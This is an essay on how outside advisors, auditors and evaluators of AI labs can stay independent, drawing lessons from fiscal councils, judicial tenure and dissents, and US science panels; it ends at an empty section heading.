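# Keeping AI oversight advisors independent of the labs they advise

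## What independence means for an advisor, and how it can be lost

Companies that build AI often ask people outside their management to judge how safely and ethically they work. Some of these people sit on ethics boards or advisory councils, such as Axon's AI Ethics Board or Meta's Oversight Board. Others test models before release, and since 2026 a few have worked inside the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are frontier AI labs (companies that build the most capable general AI models). Anyone who judges a lab from outside depends on it for most of the information they need, and often the lab also picks them, pays them and can end the arrangement.

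Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that frontier AI companies largely decide what outsiders assess, who does the assessing, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results. The companies can do this because they hold the data, logs and models. On this account, independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of a few firms.

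### Advisors, auditors, regulators and directors

An oversight advisor is a person or body outside a company's management that reviews the company's conduct and recommends changes, usually without power to order them. A company can choose to give an advisor that power, and *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats whether a board's decisions should be binding as one of five basic design choices. Kalkar and colleagues would keep even licensed evaluators advisory. Evaluators would provide their findings as evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide what to do about them.

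Like an advisor, a financial auditor cannot run the company, but an auditor has a legal right to the evidence. In Britain, according to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, auditors may look at a company's books, accounts and vouchers at any time. They can also require officers and employees to explain what the auditors find, except where lawyers' privilege applies. An ethics board normally has to ask to see an internal test result. The word "audit" is used more loosely in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading labs, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that a company's claims are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Today assessors mostly work under contracts negotiated individually with each lab, and those contracts determine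 what access they get.

Regulators can compel companies to provide evidence and to change their conduct. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model and fine a company that refuses. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. Access can extend to everything the company's own employees can reach, including the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Commission can require the company to switch off logging that would track what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, if it finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

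Company directors vote on what the company does, and a majority of them can usually replace the chief executive, so a director has some power to act on an unwelcome opinion. An advisor usually has only its opinion and whatever audience it can find. If the lab can shape that opinion or keep it from the audience, the advisor has little independent influence left.

### Five means of pressure

An advisor is independent if they can reach and state a judgment that the lab they advise dislikes without the lab making them suffer for it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition for people who test AI systems. They must be able to exercise their own judgment about methods and results, and communicate what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. The paper adds two practical conditions,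 that evaluators can run and repeat the tests and that they can keep going over time. Someone who may publish anything, but relies on free computing credits that the lab can cancel next month, doesn't meet the condition of being able to keep going.

A lab can punish an advisor for unwelcome advice, or prevent that advice, by controlling the advisor's appointment, removal, money, information and right to publish. Governments have faced the same problem with fiscal councils, which are publicly funded bodies that check a government's budget plans and forecasts. They are a useful comparison because they have no legal sanctions and can only persuade, and because the finance ministry knows more than they do, however well funded they are. The OECD's *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions*, recommendations from an organisation of mostly rich countries, cover all five forms of control.

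| Means of pressure | Everyday example | What the OECD recommends for fiscal councils |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The seller of a house hires the surveyor with a name for finding little | Choose leaders on merit and technical competence, without regard to party |
| Removal | A football club sacks the team doctor who keeps a star player off the pitch | Fix term lengths and the grounds for dismissal in legislation |
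| Money | A local newspaper gets a third of its advertising income from one car dealer | Publish the budget and, where possible, commit it for several years |
| Information | A home inspector sees only the rooms that the seller unlocks | Guarantee full and timely access in legislation |
| Right to publish | A consultant's contract lets the client leave the report in a drawer | Let the council publish in its own name, with release dates for major reports set in advance |

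The right-hand column gives examples of insulation mechanisms, which are rules or legal structures that each remove one way the advised party can pressure its advisor. A council with guaranteed funding, for example, can still find nothing if it has no right to documents.

An advisor can also depend on whoever commissions the work. When the Commission hires an outside expert to test a model under the AI Act, it has to consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the two had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. It also has to consider whether the expert has worked for the Commission before.

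### Independence on paper, in practice, and influence

Good rules do not guarantee an independent body. The best evidence comes from regulators, which political scientists have studied for longer than they have studied AI advisors. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, separate formal independence from de facto independence. A researcher can assess formal independence by reading the statute, which sets out how long the head serves, who appoints and can dismiss them, whether they can serve again, and where the budget comes from. Assessing de facto independence requires looking at behaviour, such as how often people move between the regulator and the industry, how much contact the two have, and how much outsiders influence decisions.

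Gilardi and Maggetti compared formal independence from politicians with independence in practice at 16 European regulators, and found that formal independence explained only about 5% of the differences in practice. The German financial regulator and the Swedish competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while the Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator were less so. But the sample is small, and the estimated positive effect (0.37, with a standard error of 0.43) is so imprecise that the data fit a strong link about as well as no link.

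Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about legal rules. They found that formal independence matters for actual independence, which they measured using appointments of chief executives at agencies across Western Europe. This measure captures only one kind of political interference, the choice of who gets the top job. Still, the two studies together suggest that rules help but don't guarantee independence. The rules of a lab's advisory board may help less, because a regulator's rules are set in legislation, whereas a company may have written its board's charter and may be able to rewrite it.

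An independent advisor may still be ignored. The OECD's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026) cites studies that associate fiscal councils with better compliance with budget rules and smaller errors in government forecasts. But Nicol's *Independent Fiscal Councils* lists the difficulty of achieving impact among the worries about these councils, since they depend on parliaments, the media, academics and civil society to take up their work. Publication protects an advisor's independence, and it is also how an advisor with no formal powers gets anything done.

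The opposite failure is harder to spot. If a board has learned to recommend what the lab was already planning, the lab might accept every recommendation, and the board would look very effective to anyone counting how many were accepted.

Taking part in a project can also look like influence over it, but a name on a report is poor evidence of who controlled the work. Adan and colleagues describe a 2025 international exercise in testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing, translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and had staff listed as co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running the models, though that doesn't prove it couldn't have.

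### What candour can cost

Renewal pressure is the incentive to please whoever decides on one's next term, contract or grant. A rough calculation shows how large it can get. Suppose an advisor earns a fee of F a year from a lab and expects to stay for N more years, and that publishing a critical finding raises the chance of losing the post by p. Then the expected cost of candour is

p × F × N

As an illustration, if F is $100,000, N is 4 and p is 0.5, the product is $200,000. The advisor can calculate this alone, so the pressure can exist even if the lab threatens no one.

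Paying an advisor the same fee whatever they find does not remove the pressure to please the lab. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that auditors paid this way may still suspect that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings.

A non-renewable term, a fixed period of office that nobody can extend, reduces N. Suppose the four years consist of one year left in the current term and a second three-year term that the advisor hopes to get. If second terms do not exist, N falls to 1 and the cost to $50,000. To remove the remaining $50,000, the lab also has to give up the power to dismiss at will and accept removal for cause, which allows dismissal only for stated misconduct or incapacity. Without that protection, a non-renewable term can do very little, because an advisor with four years left to run still faces the full $200,000 cost.

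Spreading the funding across several sources can lower F. If the lab supplies a fifth of the advisor's income and the other funders do not mind the criticism, the cost drops to $40,000. Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it brings in 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which here would mean $20,000 or $30,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* doubts that AI auditors could stay under such limits, given how few frontier labs there are to work for. The other funders may also mind the criticism. If all five are labs, and each would drop a critic of any of them, the cost is $200,000 again.

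The formula overstates the loss for advisors with other options, because it ignores what they could earn elsewhere. An advisor who could earn $80,000 a year elsewhere stands to lose only $20,000 a year, or $40,000 in expectation. For many others the formula understates the loss, because it counts only the fee, which may be the smallest thing they get from the lab. Some hope to work there one day. Researchers may need the lab's models for all their other work, and Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Meredith Whittaker, describe an implicit pressure on them to avoid findings that could endanger future access. Friendship also matters, since it is unpleasant to write that a safety team was careless after months of lunches with its members.

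Concern for their reputations can make auditors stricter with their largest clients, although the formula alone implies they should be most lenient with them. *Does Size Matter?* (2000), a study of how audit offices treat large clients, looked at companies that might be in financial distress. It found that the larger clients were more likely to get a going-concern report, in which the auditor publicly doubts that the business will survive. The proposed explanation is that auditors were protecting their reputations. This may not carry over to a small AI evaluator, which has less of a reputation to protect and only two or three possible clients.

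A lab can undermine independence through its choice of advisors. If it picks people who would never publish a harsh finding, it doesn't need to penalise candour.

### What full separation costs

An advisor could avoid all of this by having nothing to do with the lab, but the main argument against that is the loss of access. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that a company's own statements draw on inside knowledge but lack credibility, while outsiders without conflicts of interest often cannot see enough to assess the risk. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue for placing evaluators inside labs with roughly the access of an employee, partly because people on site pick up context and can follow up on unexpected findings. They accept that long-term proximity could threaten independence, and suggest that colleagues who do not work at the lab review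 the findings from time to time. Such reviews might catch a softened conclusion, but would probably miss a question the on-site evaluator never thought to ask.

Many of the people who understand frontier models best own shares in the companies that make them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. As a compromise, it proposes that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they examine and that everyone else on the audit disclose any stake they have.

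An independent advisor also needs to be accountable. An advisor whom nobody can question, defund or remove is free to be lazy or wrong, or to use the position for a cause of its own. Kalkar and colleagues worry about ideological capture of evaluators as well as capture by industry. The OECD's principles for fiscal councils address this by pairing protections with duties. Outside experts review a council's work, its leaders answer questions in parliament, and parliament can examine its budget and have a say in appointing and dismissing its head. This lets someone other than the finance ministry hold a bad council to account. Labs have no parliament, so a lab that wants its advisors to be both independent and accountable has to find or create another body to hold those powers.

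## Courts: life tenure, protected pay and published dissents

Governments appoint and pay judges who often have to rule against them. Lawmakers have worked on this problem for more than three centuries, so courts offer a long record of how well protections for independence work. According to a factsheet from the European Court of Human Rights, a judge has to be independent of both the executive and the parties to the case. A lab's advisor needs both kinds of independence from the same company, because the lab hires the advisor and is also the party being judged.

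### Life tenure and protected pay

Under the Stuart kings, English judges mostly held office at the king's pleasure. In 1686 James II wanted a ruling that he could exempt Catholic officers from the law barring them from their posts. He dismissed several judges who would not support him, and then won the case. Parliament responded with the Act of Settlement of 1701, which provided that judges would keep their posts for as long as they behaved well, on fixed salaries, and that the Crown could remove them if both Houses of Parliament asked for it. A judge's commission still lapsed when the monarch died, until Parliament changed this about sixty years later.

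The Act of Settlement of 1701 did not protect judges in the American colonies, and the Declaration of Independence lists the king's control over their tenure and pay among its grievances. Under Article III of the US Constitution, federal judges hold office "during good Behaviour", and Congress cannot cut their pay while they serve. Congress can remove a judge only if the House of Representatives impeaches and two-thirds of the Senate votes to convict. The House has impeached only one Supreme Court justice, Samuel Chase, in 1804. The Senate acquitted him, and Congress has never removed a justice for his or her opinions.

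Alexander Hamilton defended these rules in *Federalist* 78 and 79, two of the essays he wrote in 1788 to win support for the Constitution. He argued that courts are the weakest branch of government, because they command neither the army nor the budget, and that they need permanent tenure to stay independent. He thought judges who needed reappointment every few years would try to please whoever made the decision, whether the president, Congress or voters. He also worried that good lawyers would not give up a well-paid practice for a temporary post. On pay, he wrote that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Congress may still raise salaries, because money loses value over a long career.

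That exception leaves Congress some leverage. In 1964, after Supreme Court rulings on school prayer and electoral districts had angered many members, Congress raised lower federal judges' salaries by $7,500 and the justices' by only $4,500. Nobody's salary fell, so Article III offered no remedy.

### Single terms in Germany and Strasbourg

Hamilton's concern that judges would try to please whoever appoints them is a reason to bar reappointment, and a single fixed term does that as well as life tenure. Judges of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court serve 12 years or until they turn 68, whichever comes first, and cannot serve again. Before 1970, some of them served eight-year terms and could seek re-election. The reform that ended re-election also allowed judges to publish dissents. The two changes fit together because a signed dissent shows politicians how a judge voted, and they could hold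 that vote against a judge seeking re-election. Fixed terms also let each generation of politicians choose some of the judges, which life tenure leaves to chance.

For decades the 12-year rule was in an ordinary statute, which a simple majority could have changed. In December 2024, after watching governments in Hungary and Poland take control of their courts, the German parliament wrote the rule into the constitution. Changing it now takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

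At the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, each state nominates three candidates and a parliamentary assembly elects one of them. Until 2010 judges served six-year terms and could stand again only if their own government nominated them, even though they sat in cases against that government. To strengthen the judges' independence, the member states replaced the renewable term with a single nine-year term. Judges at the EU's Court of Justice still serve renewable six-year terms, as do those at the EFTA Court, which covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Carl Baudenbacher, a former president of the EFTA Court, told Advokatbladet, a Norwegian magazine for lawyers, that the possibility of reappointment compromises independence.

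### What happens as re-election approaches

The best-known evidence of renewal pressure on judges comes from Pennsylvania, where trial judges face a yes-or-no vote every ten years with no opponent. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, analysed 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery from the 1990s. They compared sentences at different points in a judge's term, adjusting for the offence, the defendant's record and the year, and in one version for the identity of the judge. Judges about to face the voters gave sentences roughly three to four months longer than judges who had just won. The median sentence in the sample was about 12 months. Across all the cases, the difference added between 1,818 and 2,705 years in prison. It appeared even though long terms and the lack of an opponent might be expected to make elections matter less in Pennsylvania than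 almost anywhere else.

Huber and Gordon attribute the harsher sentences before elections to what voters hear about. Newspapers report when someone leaves prison early and attacks again, but they rarely report an overlong sentence. Even a harsh judge therefore has a reason to become harsher, and Huber and Gordon estimate that the most punitive judge in the sample added about two and a half months. The figures can't show whether judges are too severe before a vote or too lenient after one. Huber and Gordon also caution that periodic review by a governor or a commission might have the same effect.

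Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, used data from the same state's sentencing commission and found support for a different pattern, in which judges with a reputation for severity become milder before an election and lenient judges become harsher. The two papers differ on the direction of the effect, but in both, an approaching election changes the sentences judges give.

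Elections could also affect sentences without judges trying to win votes, for example if judges are under stress or the police bring different cases. North Carolina allows a cleaner test because its judges rotate between districts every six months but stand for election only in their home district. *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (Abrams, Galbiati and colleagues, 2019) used data on 343,776 sentencing decisions there. Sentences rose by about 10% before an election, but only when the judge was working in their home district and had a challenger. Judges working in other districts had the same worries about their jobs, but their sentences did not change significantly.

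These effects do not appear everywhere. Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, examined ten states and found significant cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, the three that earlier researchers had studied. Virginia, which appoints its judges and almost always reappoints them, had no such cycle. In their analysis, the best predictor of a cycle was whether sitting judges faced challengers, but the fit is loose. Judges in Kentucky and Tennessee faced challengers about as often as judges in Washington, yet neither state had a significant cycle.

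This suggests that a renewable term for an advisor does less harm when renewal is almost automatic. But Pennsylvania's judges rarely lose either, and they still became harsher. An advisor may also feel more pressure than a judge, because a voter might hear about one case in ten years, while a lab can read every report before deciding on the next contract.

### Strasbourg judges before and after 2010

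In *The Impartiality of International Judges*, Voeten (2008) studied dissents at the European Court of Human Rights and found no sign that judges systematically favoured countries culturally or politically close to their own. He did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments. Those judges may have been seeking a second term, or their governments may have picked loyal people.

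The 2010 reform helps to separate these explanations because it applied at once to judges already on the court. These judges could hope for another term before the reform but not after it, and their tendency to favour the states that had nominated them fell significantly. This is more direct evidence for non-renewable terms than the American studies offer, because the reform removed renewal itself, though it concerns only one court. Molbæk-Steensig, in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, reports that judges also wrote more separate opinions after the reform, and that more of these criticised the judge's own state while fewer defended it.

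Governments can still influence judges who serve a single term. They can reward a loyal judge with another post afterwards, as Stiansen points out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*. They also choose the candidates. In *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, Voeten found that governments more supportive of European integration appointed judges who were more willing to rule against states.

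Governments can also threaten the court as a whole, and secure terms for individual judges help little if judges fear for the court. Since the mid-2000s, some important member states have harshly criticised the Strasbourg court, and there have been threats to leave. Stiansen cites evidence that over the same period the court became less likely to rule against the established democracies it relies on for support.

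### Independence in law and in fact

The previous section found that formal rules explained little of regulators' independence in practice, and research on courts offers a parallel. Feld and Voigt (2003), in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence*, scored 57 countries on the legal independence of their highest courts and separately on their actual independence. The second score drew on facts such as whether judges served out their terms and whether their pay kept its value. Only actual independence was associated with faster economic growth. *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence, a Dozen Years On* (2014) confirmed this with newer data.

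This is weak evidence about what makes judges candid. Growth has many causes, and a government that leaves its judges alone probably also treats investors and opponents better. The evidence also doesn't show that legal protections are useless, because a country can copy good rules into its constitution and then ignore them. A charter is therefore a poor measure of independence. Staton (2009), after reviewing thirteen measures, likewise concluded that legal and actual independence are distinct.

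### What a signed dissent does

In many courts, judges who disagree with the majority can publish their reasons under their own names. A dissenter can then stay on the court without seeming to endorse the ruling. Readers learn how the vote split and get an argument against the outcome from someone who heard the same evidence. The majority has to write a judgment that can withstand that argument.

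A dissenting view can also prevail later. In 1896 the US Supreme Court allowed racially segregated railway carriages in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, with only Justice John Marshall Harlan dissenting. The court unanimously rejected segregation in public schools in 1954. In 2007 the majority threw out Lilly Ledbetter's claim for unequal pay because she had filed it too late. In her dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg called on Congress to change the law, and Congress did so in January 2009. Her dissent, much like an advisor's report, had no legal force, and it worked because Congress agreed with it and had the power to act.

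Some courts keep all disagreement secret, partly to protect the authority of their rulings. A government that has lost a case can quote a dissent as proof that the law was unclear. Some evidence supports this worry. Among 1,272 orders that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights made against states, the average predicted chance of full compliance was 24% for orders with a dissent and 56% for unanimous ones, after adjusting for the type of order and signs of resistance by the state. At the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, states took about five months longer to comply when a judge had dissented in their favour. But controversial cases probably produce both dissents and defiance, and even a fairly weak unmeasured factor like this could explain the Inter-American result.

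Keeping votes secret can also protect judges, since a government that doesn't know how its judge voted can't easily punish the judge for it. The American scholars Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argue that an international court can fully have at most two of three things: independent judges, judges who answer to governments through reappointment, and openness about who voted for what. They call this the judicial trilemma.

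| Court | Term | Can judges serve again? | Signed dissents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | Life | Does not arise | Yes |
| German Federal Constitutional Court | 12 years | No | Yes |
| European Court of Human Rights | 9 years | No | Yes |
| International Court of Justice | 9 years | Yes | Yes |
| EU Court of Justice | 6 years | Yes | No |

The International Court of Justice has the riskiest arrangement for judges because its votes are public and its terms are renewable, so governments can see how judges voted before deciding whether to re-elect them. Secret votes at the EU court protect judges only partly. *Shaping the Bench*, a study of reappointments there, found that governments still considered judges' ideology and how much impact they had. A member's right to have dissent published is therefore safest when the member's term can't be renewed.

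### Poland's attempt to retire its judges

In 2018 a new Polish law cut the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65 and applied the change to judges already in office. It affected 27 of the 72 judges, including the court's president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, whose six-year constitutional term ran until 2020. Judges over 65 could ask Poland's president to let them stay for three more years, and then for another three. The law gave him no criteria to follow, and the judges could not challenge a refusal in court. In effect, the law let the government remove many senior judges at once and put those it kept on renewable terms.

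The European Commission took Poland to the EU Court of Justice, relying on Article 19(1) of the Treaty on European Union. The court had only recently interpreted that article as requiring states to protect the independence of national courts that may rule on EU law. As Seierstad explains, it did so in a case that Portuguese judges brought over cuts to their pay. The judges lost because the cuts were temporary and covered much of the public sector, but the ruling gave the Commission its argument against Poland.

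Poland said it was only aligning judges' retirement age with the general one. In June 2019 the court doubted this, noting that the law affected about a third of the judges and let the president choose who stayed. It held that a state may cut short a judge's service only for a legitimate reason and by proportionate means. It ruled that Poland had broken the treaty.

Speed mattered as much as the principle. In October 2018 the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the law while the case went on, and by the end of the year Poland had passed a new law reinstating the judges. When the court ruled against a similar cut to the retirement age in Hungary in 2012, Hungary had already given many of the senior posts to other people. Even in Poland the victory was partial, because the government kept up the pressure through a new disciplinary chamber for judges. In 2021 the EU court fined Poland €1 million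 a day for failing to suspend the chamber.

### The costs of life tenure

Life tenure lets judges choose when to leave, and American justices often retire when a president they like can choose the successor. A justice who waits too long may be replaced by a president they oppose. Ginsburg stayed on through Barack Obama's presidency and died in September 2020, and Donald Trump filled her seat within weeks. The number of justices a president appoints also depends heavily on chance. Jimmy Carter appointed none in four years, while Trump appointed three in his first term.

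Supreme Court appointments also last longer than they used to. Steven Calabresi and James Lindgren (2006), in *Term Limits for the Supreme Court*, calculated that justices who left before 1970 had served about 15 years on average, and those who left afterwards about 26. Longer tenure gives presidents a reason to choose young candidates and leads the parties to fight harder over each appointment.

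Life tenure can keep judges in office after their judgment has declined. Justice William O. Douglas had a severe stroke at the end of 1974 but did not retire until the following November, and in the meantime his colleagues agreed to put off cases in which his vote would have been decisive. Hamilton opposed a compulsory retirement age because he thought judgment usually lasts well into old age. Even when it does, knowledge can become outdated, and this happens faster in some fields than in law. An AI advisor appointed for life in 2016, for example, would have started before anyone had built a modern large language model.

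A popular alternative to life tenure on the Supreme Court is a single 18-year term. With nine justices and staggered terms, one seat would open every two years, so each president would fill two seats per four-year term. Justices would have less reason to time their retirement, and presidents would have less reason to prefer young nominees. But a party that won three presidential elections in a row would choose six of the nine justices, and a hostile Senate could still refuse to confirm anyone. The change may also need a constitutional amendment. Justices due to leave at 65 might start thinking about their next employer, so some versions would move them to a lower federal court for life.

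A single 18-year term would give justices almost as much independence as life tenure does, and it is long enough for them to learn the work and outlast the politicians who appointed them.

### Binding rulings and outside enforcement

A company that is sued can't decline to be judged, and if it loses, it is bound by the ruling. Courts have no force of their own, as Hamilton said, but officials and police normally carry out their orders. An advisor usually has no such authority over a lab. The lab can avoid asking about a model it expects the advisor to criticize, or hear the criticism and release the model anyway.

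Judges also have other institutions to defend their protections. Congress can't remove the salary clause on its own, because an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses and the approval of three-quarters of the states. Poland's judges had the European Commission to sue for them and a court outside the country that could impose fines. Meta's Oversight Board, which people often liken to a court, has only the authority over Meta's decisions that Meta agreed to give it. If a lab cut short the terms of its ethics board, the members could protest or resign, but they would have no case to bring without a contract or trust deed that they or someone else could enforce.

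## Scientific academies and government science panels

A scientific academy cannot give orders, so it resembles an ethics board or an outside evaluator more closely than a court does. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private non-profit body that Congress chartered in 1863 to investigate scientific questions whenever a government department asks. Two sister academies, for engineering and medicine, joined it later. Existing members elect new ones for life, and no president or agency has a vote.

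Most of the academies' advice comes from committees assembled for a single study and disbanded afterwards. Committee members are unpaid, and many belong to none of the three academies. In the mid-2010s, the National Academies said they produced 200 to 300 reports a year, on subjects from underage drinking to the Hubble Telescope.

### One study from contract to publication

A National Academies study usually begins when a government agency wants a question answered and has money to pay for the work. At the end of 2015, Congress told the Department of Agriculture to pay the academies to review how the government writes its dietary guidelines, after complaints that the experts who prepare them were biased. The first resulting report was *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017).

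The sponsor has the most influence at the start, when it and academy staff agree on a "statement of task" listing the questions the committee will answer. The sponsor can try to keep unwelcome questions off that list. According to the National Academy of Engineering, outside reviewers later check that the report does not go beyond its task, so these limits apply until the end of the study.

The academies then choose the committee. The sponsor may suggest names, but the president of the National Academy of Sciences, whom its members elect, approves the appointments. The academies publish a provisional list for public comment, and candidates declare their financial interests.

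Since 1997, US law has barred federal agencies from using an academy committee's advice if any part of the federal government actually managed or controlled the committee. An agency that interferes risks being unable to use a report it paid for. According to CSPI, an American consumer group, Congress also required the academies to seek a balance of viewpoints and to avoid scientists with direct conflicts of interest, unless their expertise is essential and not available elsewhere.

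Committees hear evidence in public, and the sponsor can give its views there. They deliberate in private, which the academies say protects them from "political, special interest, and sponsor influence".

The draft next goes to outside experts whose names the committee does not know. Under the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, neither the sponsor nor the public may see the report until it has cleared this review. The committee must respond to the reviewers' comments but may disagree with them, and independent monitors check the responses. The sponsor cannot ask for changes to the finished report and has no right to redact it, although the law lets the academies withhold material such as classified information from the public version.

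The dietary committee used this freedom to advise the department that had paid for its report to give up some control over its advisors. It recommended that an outside party screen nominees for the government's own dietary panel, and that the public see a provisional list, with any known conflicts, before the government appointed anyone.

Committees aim for consensus, but a member who cannot agree may publish a dissent in the report. The economist Anthony Lo Sasso did so in 2011, when the medical academy advised the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) on which preventive services insurers should cover for women at no charge. He objected that the committee had mixed evidence with advocacy. The academy printed his statement in an appendix, with a reply from the rest of the committee. HHS still adopted the recommendations within two weeks. Such dissents are rare, perhaps partly because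 a committee can keep softening its wording until every member accepts it.

### Contracts, reserves and donors

Committee members are unpaid, so they lose no fee if the sponsor dislikes their report. The academies themselves are more exposed to pressure from sponsors, because federal agencies have long paid for well over half of their work, and the staff who organise studies and help draft reports depend on future contracts.

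A sponsor can stop a study even if it has no power to edit the report. In August 2017 the Interior Department told the academies to halt a $1 million study of whether surface coal mining in Appalachia harms the health of people living nearby. The department said it was reviewing its grants. The academies replied that the study was important and they were ready to resume it, but the committee never finished it.

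In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled dozens of the academies' contracts, and the academies laid off staff. The administration was cutting research spending across the government, so the cancellations are poor evidence that it was punishing the academies for particular reports. But the cancellations left the academies with fewer other clients to rely on if a report offends an agency.

The academies can partly avoid this by paying for studies from their reserves. In July 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed withdrawing its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on emissions from cars. The academies paid for their own review of the science rather than wait for a sponsor, and published it in September, before the EPA's deadline for public comments. Their committee concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate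 and that the evidence for it had since strengthened. The EPA withdrew the finding anyway in February 2026.

Because the academies paid for the study themselves, they could choose its question, and no agency could cancel it. But reserves that cover one quick review will not cover a year's work.

Private donations reduce dependence on the government but bring other problems. In 2023 the *New York Times* reported that members of the Sackler family had given the academies about $19 million. Some of the donors belonged to the branch that owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Over the same period, the academies were advising the government on pain and opioids. The academies said that they had never used the money for advice on opioids and that legal restrictions prevented them from returning it. In 2024 the National Academy of Sciences asked a court to let it remove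 the Sackler name and use the funds, by then worth about $30 million, for other purposes.

It is hard to tell from the academies' opioid work whether the donations mattered. In a 2011 report, the academies argued for wider access to pain relief. POGO (2021), a group that monitors the US government, cites reports that nine of the 19 panel members had ties to painkiller makers within three years of working on it. But in 2017, while they still held the Sackler money, the academies urged the Food and Drug Administration to consider opioids' harm to the wider public, as well as to patients, when regulating them. They would not have given that advice to please Purdue. If industry influenced the 2011 report, the panel members' own ties are a more direct route than an endowment most of them had nothing to do with.

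### Counting conflicts of interest

The academies have drawn more criticism for how they handle members' ties than for their donors. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) objected to a 14-member committee that reported on alleged overcharging by drug companies. Two members had disclosed conflicts, and seven more had undisclosed ties.

The best-known count of conflicts of interest on an academy committee concerns a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. In a 2017 *PLOS ONE* paper, Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab found that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts, none of which the report disclosed.

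The academies at first dismissed the analysis as an unfair attack on a "tested and trusted" policy, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. About a month later they agreed to review the policy, last updated in 2003. According to The Scientist's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, in May 2017 the academies began, with immediate effect, to print disclosures in their reports, not just online, and to apply the same conflict rules to their staff.

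This dispute is partly about what counts as a conflict. The academies' 2003 policy covered only current interests that could significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. CSPI's study of academy panels counted any relevant financial tie from the previous five years, and CSPI concluded that the academies had seriously breached the rules on both conflicts and balance. A professor whose company grant ended last spring would have a direct conflict under CSPI's definition but none under the academies'. CSPI's definition is the better guide to renewal pressure, since someone who took a company's money two years ago may well hope for more, but it would also exclude many of the people who know the subject.

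Krimsky and Schwab could do the count without special access because the academies name their committee members and academic scientists' grants and patents can be found in public records. The academies changed their rules soon afterwards, under criticism they had at first rejected.

### The dismissal of the US vaccine committee

An agency cannot fire the members of an academy committee it dislikes, but the members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) had no such protection. Since 1964 ACIP has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on who should receive which vaccines. The CDC's director can adopt, change or reject its recommendations. Once the director adopts one, health insurers have to cover the vaccine, so ACIP has more practical influence than most advisors.

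The US health secretary appoints the members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). On 9 June 2025 the secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, removed all 17. Under federal regulations, whoever appoints an advisory committee's members can dismiss them at will unless a statute or similar authority provides otherwise. The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that governs these committees, does not specify grounds for dismissal.

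In the 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines*, Kennedy presented the removals as a way to avoid conflicts of interest. But researchers publishing in *JAMA* later that year found that the share of ACIP members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024.

HHS also cited the timing of appointments. Good Morning America reported that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that the Trump administration would have had to wait until 2028 to choose a majority. Staggered terms are supposed to make a new administration wait, but Kennedy could dismiss members before their terms ended.

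He announced the first replacements two days after the removals. Choosing members had previously taken about two years and involved a wide call for candidates and a detailed review of each one. HHS also removed medical organisations from the working groups that study the evidence before the committee votes.

The new committee soon changed the recommendations:

- In June 2025 it voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative.
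- In September it stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines as routine and left the choice to patients and their doctors.
- In December it voted 8 to 3 to leave hepatitis B vaccination of newborns to individual decisions if the mother tests negative for the virus.

In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routinely recommended childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting ACIP, even though Kennedy had chosen the committee's members.

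### What the courts could repair

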